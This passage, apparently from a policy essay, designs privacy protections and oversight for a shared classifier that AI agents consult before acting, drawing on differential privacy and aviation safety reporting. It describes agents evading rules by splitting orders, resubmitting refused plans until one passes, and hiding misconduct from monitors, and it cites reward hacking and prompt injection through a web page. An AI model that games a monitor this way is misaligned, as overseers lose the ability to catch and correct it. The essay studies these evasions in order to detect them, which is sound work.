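The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen models, which Clio's prompts were not written for. The results for Claude are a better guide to Anthropic's own system, though even 2% may be too high because Anthropic can run Clio on millions of chats. But a shared conduct classifier might collect only a few thousand queries a month, so the results from small collections could be more relevant to its owner.

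Business secrets also leaked. An attacker who knew a company's name and the type of app it was building recovered the company's access key, a password for software, from 56 of 100 invented chats. The test was easier for the attacker than most real cases would be, because each chat included a request for the model to reproduce the key exactly.

The researchers tested Clio's audit step on 163 summaries from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and the auditing model flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top grade, partly because they contained no names or locations, although age, gender and symptoms together were enough to identify the target.

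Anthropic reported that outside testers could not identify any users during a pilot that gave external researchers access to Clio. Annamalai and colleagues object that the testers did not consider that a researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could plant chats. Their objection applies even more to a shared classifier, since any operator could send it queries and a rival retailer would have a motive to.

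Summaries that quote conversations can leak private information even without an attacker. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted unique strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the summaries quoted examples, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings leaked at least one, but only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings (2.8%) appeared.

Mehta then dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and masked anything that looked like contact details. None of the planted strings leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The result partly reflects the test's design, because the masking searched for patterns like those of the planted strings. It could not search for a secret with no fixed pattern, such as a plan to close a warehouse.

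### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces these rules of thumb with a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result. A system M satisfies it if, for every two collections x and x′ that differ by one record, and for every set of possible results E:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A lower ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure, such as one in 100,000. If δ is zero, adding or removing one record can make a result at most e^ε times as likely.

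Suppose a classifier's owner wants to publish how many queries last month concerned split orders, and the true number is 1,200. One query changes the count by at most 1, so the owner adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. This distribution is symmetrical and peaks sharply at zero. If ε is 1, the owner might publish 1,198 or 1,201, and the error is less than 3 about 95% of the time.

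Suppose a competitor thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain retailer sent one of those queries. Even if the competitor knows every other query in the log, the published count can raise that estimate to at most 23%.

| ε | Error in the count, 95% of the time | Highest the competitor's 10% estimate can rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Up to 30 | 11% |
| 1 | Up to 3 | 23% |
| 5 | Less than 1 | 94% |

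Each additional statistic about the same queries weakens the protection, because the ε values add up. Five statistics with an ε of 1 each can reveal as much as one with an ε of 5.

### What Urania loses

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds Clio's process around differential privacy. The system groups conversations with a private clustering method, adds noise to the size of each group and skips any group whose noisy size is too small. A model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword totals. The model that writes the summary receives only the top keywords, so it can't quote the conversations.

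To measure what is lost, Liu and colleagues checked how many topics from a simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. In the table, ε is the total for clustering, cluster sizes, keyword totals and the keyword list.

| Total ε | Topics that Urania covered |
|---|---|
| No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Tightening Urania's privacy protection cut the number of topic clusters from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting, with a total ε of 5, did not give a strong guarantee, because a 10% suspicion could in theory still rise to about 94%.

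Urania's protection in practice may be better than its formal guarantee, which covers the worst possible case. An ε of 25 allows a result to become 72 billion times as likely, so it guarantees almost no privacy. Yet when Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania with that ε, only 48% of the attacker's guesses were right with Claude models, compared with 100% against Clio. With an ε of 50 and Qwen models, every guess was right.

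Urania's remaining summaries were not obviously worse than the non-private ones. A language model that compared the two kinds preferred Urania's 62–70% of the time, although both scored below 1.4 out of 5 when the model graded them separately. An institution using Urania would probably get usable descriptions of common questions but miss many rare ones, including new ways to get around a rule.

### Operators with many queries

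Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, but an operator's agents may send hundreds of queries. If one retailer sent 200 of the 1,200 queries about split orders, removing that retailer would lower the count to 1,000, and noise of up to 3 would not hide the difference. In the formula, the retailer's ε would be 200 times the ε for one query, so its protection would be weaker.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, September 2026) describes a system that protects all of a user's records together by capping each user's total contribution. If the cap is B, the noise has scale B/ε, where ε is the privacy parameter. With an ε of 1, the noise scale would equal whatever cap the owner of the query log chose.

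| Most queries counted per operator | Error from noise, 95% of the time | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Up to 600 | The noise can be half the true count |
| 10 | Up to 30 | The count omits most queries from large operators |
| 1 | Up to 3 | The count shows how many operators asked, not how often |

The cap of one is probably the most useful here, because an institution checking whether its rule is unclear mainly needs to know how many operators found it unclear.

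Razeghi's system also fixes its list of concepts before it processes any private records, so the labels can't leak anything. The model that writes the report receives only the noisy totals, and a checking program rejects any claim that the totals don't support. In tests on Amazon and Yelp reviews with a cap of one, the versions that added noise to every total kept nearly all the weight of the ten most common concepts. In a separate test that protected single records, concepts that few records mentioned seldom appeared in the results.

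These tests used reviews rather than queries, but they suggest that an owner could protect whole operators and still learn about common subjects. A fixed list would miss a workaround that nobody had thought of. The cap also requires identifiers that show which agents belong to the same operator.

### Why hiding operators also hides intent

Evidence of intent has to be about a particular operator, and differential privacy limits what a result can reveal about any one operator. It does this by capping the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of evidence. Suppose the owner publishes a noisy count of operators whose logs look evasive, with an ε of 1. Any published count is then at most about 2.7 times as likely if a given operator's log looks evasive as if it doesn't.

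If 1 in 1,000 operators is evasive, the published count can raise the probability that any one of them is evasive to at most 0.27%. To make evasion more likely than not, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 999, which requires an ε above 6.9. At that level, the guarantee gives the operator very little protection. A better algorithm could not remove this limit, because any result that gave strong evidence against one operator would break the guarantee.

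Privacy-protecting statistics can still help someone judge an individual case. An owner could publish noisy averages of normal behaviour, such as how often a particular model retries after a refusal in a session of a given length. An investigator who had lawfully opened one operator's log could then compare that log with the averages without reading any other operator's.

### Opening records past a threshold

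In a two-stage design, software would first scan the sealed log and count the flags against each operator without showing anyone the queries. If an operator's count passed a threshold, an independent reviewer would decide whether to unseal the flagged entries.

The owner can split the encryption key to each operator's records so that the owner and the reviewer must combine their parts to open them. Encryption can also keep the records closed until the number of flags reaches a threshold. Each flag releases one piece of a second key, and too few pieces reveal nothing.

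Apple designed a system like this in 2021 to find known images of child abuse among users' uploaded photos. The system would have let Apple open matching photos only after about 30 matches, and a person would then have checked them. Critics feared that governments would demand searches for other images, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022. The owner of a sealed query log could face similar pressure, since someone could widen the search by changing the detector without changing how the log is sealed.

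To estimate how many honest operators would cross the threshold, suppose 10,000 operators each run 100 sessions, and ten of them are evasive in ten sessions each. As before, the detector flags 90% of evasive sessions and 1% of honest ones. The last column shows the chance of catching an operator who evades less often.

| Flags needed | Honest operators past the threshold | Evasive operators past the threshold | Chance of catching an operator that is evasive in only three sessions |
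|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 790 | 10 | 89% |
| 5 | About 34 | 10 | 20% |
| 7 | About 1 | 10 | 1% |

The excellent result for a threshold of seven in catching persistent evaders depends on the assumption that false alarms are independent. An honest operator may have told its agents to revise and resubmit every refused plan, which could trigger a flag in session after session. If 1% of honest operators have agents set up in ways that produce at least seven flags, about 100 of them would cross every threshold in the table. Only about one in 11 of the operators past a threshold of seven would then be evasive.

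The threshold must also depend on how much an operator uses the classifier. An honest operator with 1,000 sessions would get ten false flags on average and would reach a threshold of five 97% of the time.

The reviewer's approval is therefore essential, and it should require both the flags and evidence from outside the log. Even so, the flag counts are sensitive. If a regulator or a competitor learned that an operator had passed the threshold, the operator could suffer before anyone checked whether the flags were right.

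Two AI companies have built systems that partly follow this pattern. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing automatically looks for patterns across a customer's interactions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer receives the full alert and can share the conversations, for instance to appeal. When OpenAI announced the system in August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could yet check the company's claim.

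Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November. Customers can store the conversations in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, while automated systems analyse a rolling window of them. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that an alert contains no prompts or responses, and that the customer's security team investigates it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers wanted their own staff to investigate alerts, because strict rules govern who may see some of their information.

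Both systems leave the customer in charge of the second stage. This suits a bank that wants to know whether one of its agents has gone beyond its instructions or someone has stolen its credentials, but not a case in which the operator is the suspect, because the operator would receive the warning and control the evidence. A shared conduct classifier would need a reviewer who could open records without the operator's consent. The classifier's owner would also need to keep a digital fingerprint of each record, so that the operator could not delete or alter a record unnoticed.

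### Where the scanning happens

An operator could run the detector on its own machines and report only totals or flags, without sharing the queries themselves. But it could also study the detector to find out what it misses, or remove the worst entries from the log before scanning it. The owner could not compare queries from different operators. Local scanning is therefore best suited to operators that want to supervise their own agents.

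With secure hardware, an operator can have its queries scanned on someone else's computer. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that hides a program's data even from the people who run the computer. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes how this protection can extend to the graphics chips that run AI models. The data stays encrypted on its way to the graphics chip, which decrypts it only inside a protected region of its memory. The hardware also provides signed proof of which program is running, through a process called remote attestation, and an operator could check this proof before sending its queries.

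In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI's Tetali argues for using such hardware in safety monitoring and names appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates matter because attestation can show that a new detector is running, but not that it looks only for what the operator agreed to. Someone independent would have to inspect every version.

The hardware can also fail. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* notes that researchers are still finding new processor flaws eight years after Spectre and Meltdown, which let programs read data that should have been off limits to them. It adds that these designs are hard for outsiders to verify, so an operator would have to trust the chipmaker a great deal.

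Encrypted matching, which has a narrower use, lets two parties find the entries their records share without showing each other the rest. The owners of two classifiers could use it to check whether an operator submitted a plan to one classifier after the other had refused it. An auditor could also use it to compare refused plans with a supplier's invoices.

Exact matching would miss a reworded question, so the parties would need to compare fixed fields such as the supplier, the total and the date. These fields are easy to guess, so if the parties exchanged a scrambled code for each entry, one of them could scramble every likely combination and look for the same codes. With 1,000 suppliers and 100,000 possible amounts, there are only 100 million combinations, which an ordinary computer could try in minutes. Stronger methods prevent this guessing, but a dishonest party can still submit invented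 entries to see which match, so someone has to limit how many entries each side may submit.

| Method | Who could still misuse it | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning on the operator's machines | The operator, by altering the log or the detector | Flags or totals, and the detector itself |
| Secure hardware | The chipmaker, or whoever updates the detector | Flags, and possibly the queries if the hardware has a flaw |
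| Encrypted matching | Either party, by submitting guesses | The matching entries, and often the size of each party's log |

For a shared classifier, secure hardware combined with split keys seems the most promising choice, because it can compare operators' queries and still require a reviewer's approval before anyone reads them. It would not hide the timing or number of an operator's queries. A watchful outsider could learn a lot from a sudden burst of queries to a classifier that handles takeover rules. An operator could hide the burst by sending dummy queries all year, but these would distort the averages that investigators need to judge honest behaviour.

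## What should a flagged log be allowed to trigger?

A flag that is right 8% of the time is a poor reason to fine an operator, but it may be a good enough reason to hold an order for ten minutes. A response is worthwhile when:

chance of evasion > cost if the agent was honest ÷ (cost if honest + benefit if evasive)

If a manager's review costs $25 and a forbidden purchase costs $500, as before, holding an order for review is worthwhile once the chance of evasion passes about 5%. Suspending the agent for a week might cost an honest operator $5,000 and save $5,000 if the agent is evasive, so suspension is worthwhile only if that chance passes 50%.

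The table ranks six responses by the harm they do when the agent was honest.

| Response | Harm if the agent was honest | Evidence needed beyond the pattern of questions | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify the rule | Almost none | Unrelated operators had trouble at the same point | Whoever wrote the rule |
| Ask the agent to explain | A short delay | None | Software |
| Pause for human review | A late order | The next action would be costly or hard to undo | Software, under limits the operator set in advance |
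| Restrict the agent | Days of lost work | The agent acted against a verdict, or a rerun shows that the refusal caused the split | The operator |
| Tell other parties | Lost business that a correction may not restore | A confirmed violation and a specific danger to those parties | An independent reviewer |
| Penalise the operator | Fines or a lost licence | Proof of a forbidden act and of the operator's part in it | A court or regulator, after a hearing |

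An agent's explanation proves little if nobody can check it. Reviewers should therefore ask for facts, such as which warehouses will receive the goods, that they can check against the supplier's delivery records. They can also pause the agent without reaching a conclusion about it, as auto mode does after three denials in a row.

Other parties often need to know about a danger but not whose log revealed it. If a supplier's web page contains hidden instructions to split orders, other operators need a warning about the page. Passing on names can also stop people from sharing information. AVweb's *The Close Calls We Don’t Talk About* reports that pilots and controllers sometimes withhold safety information from airports because open-records laws could make it public, even though the airport is usually the one that can change a confusing sign.

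*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI lab whose own safety and security teams investigate moderately serious alerts. That is reasonable when a lab is deciding whether to restrict its own agent. For penalties, *Beyond Training* (2026) offers the example of aviation, which keeps operators, regulators and investigators separate. Without that separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

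### Repairing the cause first

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, models when penalising an agent for whatever a detector catches teaches it to hide its misconduct. Hiding pays better than open misconduct if:

d_O − d_K > c

d_O is the chance that the monitor detects open misconduct, d_K is the chance that it detects hidden misconduct, and c is how much hiding reduces the agent's net reward, where a finished task earns 1.

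Suppose a detector catches 90% of openly split orders and 40% of disguised ones, and disguising a split reduces the agent's payoff by 0.1. The difference in detection rates, 0.5, is larger than that reduction, so the penalty encourages disguise. If the agent can't complete the task honestly and splitting the order reduces its payoff by another 0.05, it will give up only if the detector catches more than 85% of disguised splits.

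Hochberg finds two alternatives that do not necessarily favour hiding. The developer can stop rewarding the forbidden result, whether or not the monitor catches it, or it can add a reward for honest reports that a task is impossible and check a sample of them. For the purchasing agent, the first would mean scoring a split order as a failure, and the second would mean giving credit for sending the purchase to a manager.

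The model is theoretical, and the data Hochberg reanalysed are less worrying. The data come from published training runs in which coding models could pass a visible test without solving the whole problem. Large gaps between results on the visible test and the full set appeared in 21 of 29 runs with no penalty from a deception detector, but in only 13 of 90 with the strongest penalty. So penalties don't always backfire, but a developer can't tell from a fall in flags alone whether a penalty has worked.

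### When the rule is the problem

Many near-variants of a query may mean the rule is unclear. An honest agent whose $14,000 order is too large may need several more queries to find out how the limit is counted.

Counting how many unrelated operators send a near-variant of a refused query under the same rule can help show whether the rule itself prompts the behavior. Suppose 5% of honest operators do this under an ordinary rule, but 120 of 400 retailers (30%) do it under the spending limit. If evasion is rare, most of the 120 are honest. If 90% of evasive operators would send a near-variant under either rule, the pattern's likelihood ratio for evasion is 18 under an ordinary rule but only about 3 under the spending limit.

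The retailers must really be unrelated, since agents that run on the same model or purchasing software may share a quirk. Many evasive operators could also find the same profitable loophole. An institution could put the disputed question to a human jury, and a split jury would suggest that the rule is unclear. It could also publish a clarification, after which honest agents should stop sending variants and evasive ones would look for another gap.

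Operators that keep separate query logs could miss a shared misunderstanding, as airlines did in 1974. That December, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned only its own pilots.

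### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The crash helped persuade the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to start a reporting programme in 1975. Most aviation organisations opposed it because they distrusted the FAA. The agency had withdrawn immunity about a year into an earlier scheme for reporting near-collisions, and reports had largely stopped.

According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), the number of safety reports rose about tenfold after NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began receiving them in place of the FAA in April 1976. The FAA had already offered to waive penalties in 1975, so the change of recipient probably contributed a great deal to the increase. But aviation organisations also began recommending the programme to their members, so the two effects are hard to separate.

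The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current bargain. NASA removes names from the reports and returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, who can keep it as a receipt. The FAA promises not to seek the reports or use them for enforcement. If it learns of a violation from another source, it may still record the violation, but it won't fine the reporter or suspend their licence if:

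- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years;
- the person reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 106,087 in all of 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million. NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a problem, roughly one for every 280 reports.

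Some alerts led directly to clearer instructions. Two pilots reported that Las Vegas controllers had assigned an altitude too low to guarantee clearance over nearby terrain. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure. In 2023 an alert showed that a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart gave different directions for the same holding pattern, and the FAA arranged a correction.

NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents its reporting system prevented. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, argued that the agency already knew about most of the problems in the reports. He also said that the immunity pilots got for filing reports had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots over two years in which the FAA completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

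A congressman replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA within 45 days. The two sides compromised, and a report now protects only the person who files it, instead of everyone involved. The number of reports has since grown enormously, which suggests that a limited promise of protection can be enough to get people to report, although easier electronic filing may explain some of the growth.

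A large number of reports isn't evidence of widespread wrongdoing. According to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, NASA called the 2023 total of reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture". An operator whose agents ask many questions deserves the same presumption.

An institution that runs a shared classifier should have a deadline for clarifying a rule that confuses many operators, or for explaining why it won't, because collecting reports achieves little if nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that unclear guidance had led some helicopter operators to think that published altitudes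 kept them apart from airplanes. The Federal Aviation Administration also had data on repeated close encounters but did not act in time.

NASA's reporting system is only partly comparable to a query log, because people choose to send NASA a report, usually after something has gone wrong. An agent's queries enter the log automatically before it acts. Copying all of NASA's protections would also prevent investigators from using the log to prove intent. The system's most useful feature to copy is its separation of learning from punishment. Rule-makers could see where operators get confused without learning their names, while investigators would need outside evidence to open a sealed log.

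A duty to consult could also fit this arrangement. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that EU aviation law makes some reports mandatory but also requires that identities be removed and that people who report not be punished.

### A safe harbour for agents that ask

A safe harbour protects people from penalties if they meet set conditions. It could protect an operator whose agent asked the classifier before acting, described the whole plan truthfully and followed the verdict. If the classifier had wrongly permitted the plan, the operator would have to stop or undo it but would not be penalised. No one would restrict the agent for having asked. The protection would not cover crimes, just as it doesn't in aviation.

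These conditions should depend on facts that someone can check. The FAA's requirement that a violation be "inadvertent" to qualify for a waiver of sanction shows the danger of a vaguer test. Shackelford's *Proving inadvertence to support an ASRP waiver of sanction not as easy* describes a ruling that denied a pilot the waiver because the conduct, though not deliberate, was not inadvertent either.

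An agent could try to exploit the safe harbour by revising a forbidden plan and resubmitting it until the classifier permits it. Suppose the classifier wrongly permits 5% of forbidden plans, and the result for each version is independent. An agent that tries 20 versions will get at least one permitted 64% of the time. If only the final verdict counted, the safe harbour would then protect that agent.

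A truthful description should therefore include any earlier refusal, such as the one for the $14,000 order. The classifier could then judge the whole plan, and the log would show whether the agent had mentioned the refusal. This places almost no burden on an honest agent.

Disclosure can't stop an agent from first trying different versions on a private copy of the classifier, so the operator should also have to give up any profit from a wrongly permitted action, even though it pays no penalty. The operator could keep the profit if nobody noticed the mistake, but that would also be true without a safe harbour.

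This rule would also cost honest operators money. In the earlier model, the action is worth $20,000, and an operator that follows a fallible classifier takes a forbidden action 2% of the time. Giving up the profit from those actions would cost it an average of $400 per decision, far less than the classifier's answer is worth.

Agents might also query the classifier about every action as insurance, like the pilots with blank forms. This is less of a problem here, because the agent has to ask before acting and obey a refusal.

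### Notice, explanation and correction

In the earlier example, about 11 of every 12 flagged sessions were honest, so operators need a chance to explain. Before anyone restricts an agent on a regulator's behalf, tells other parties or imposes a penalty, the operator should receive the flagged queries, the rule and the reason for suspicion. A pause can come first, but notice should follow immediately. An investigator might also delay notice if the operator could destroy evidence outside the logs, such as messages to employees.

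The operator should be able to read its own log at any time, but not the detector's exact thresholds. The operator might find that someone had stolen an agent's identifier, or that a verdict arrived only after the agent had acted. Someone other than the person who raised the suspicion should consider the operator's explanation.

Corrections to the log should be dated additions, because overwriting an entry would look like tampering and could hide what information the agent had at the time. If a verdict is found to be wrong, the classifier's owner should review every flag that relied on it and tell anyone who received the mistaken information.

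The owner should delete log entries and any flags on them after a fixed period long enough for an ordinary audit. An operator should not be able to erase queries under investigation, but investigations should also have a time limit so that the owner can't keep the records forever.

### Full logging or none?

The best argument for full logging is that nobody knows in advance which queries will matter. The query about the $14,000 order looks routine until the agent splits the order. A log that kept only refusals would also lose the ordinary queries that show whether it was unusual for the agent to stop asking later. Full logging also helps honest operators, who may need to prove that they asked.

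The argument for keeping no log is strongest when other records, such as invoices, can prove a violation. Evasive operators can use private copies of the classifier, so the official log may mostly contain questions from honest operators, some of whom will stop asking if they are logged. Keeping no log also removes the risk that someone steals it or a court orders its disclosure.

The second argument seems stronger for routine purchasing, but it is weaker for actions that leave few other records and for offences that require proof that someone knew the rule.

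As a compromise, a classifier could give the operator a signed receipt for each query and verdict, much as NASA returns a receipt to reporters, and then delete the operator's identity from its own copy. The operator could prove that its agent had asked, and the rule-maker could still study the questions. To stop operators from showing only the favourable receipts, the classifier could number each operator's receipts in order, so that a missing refusal would leave a gap. An operator could still hide its questions by producing no receipts at all.
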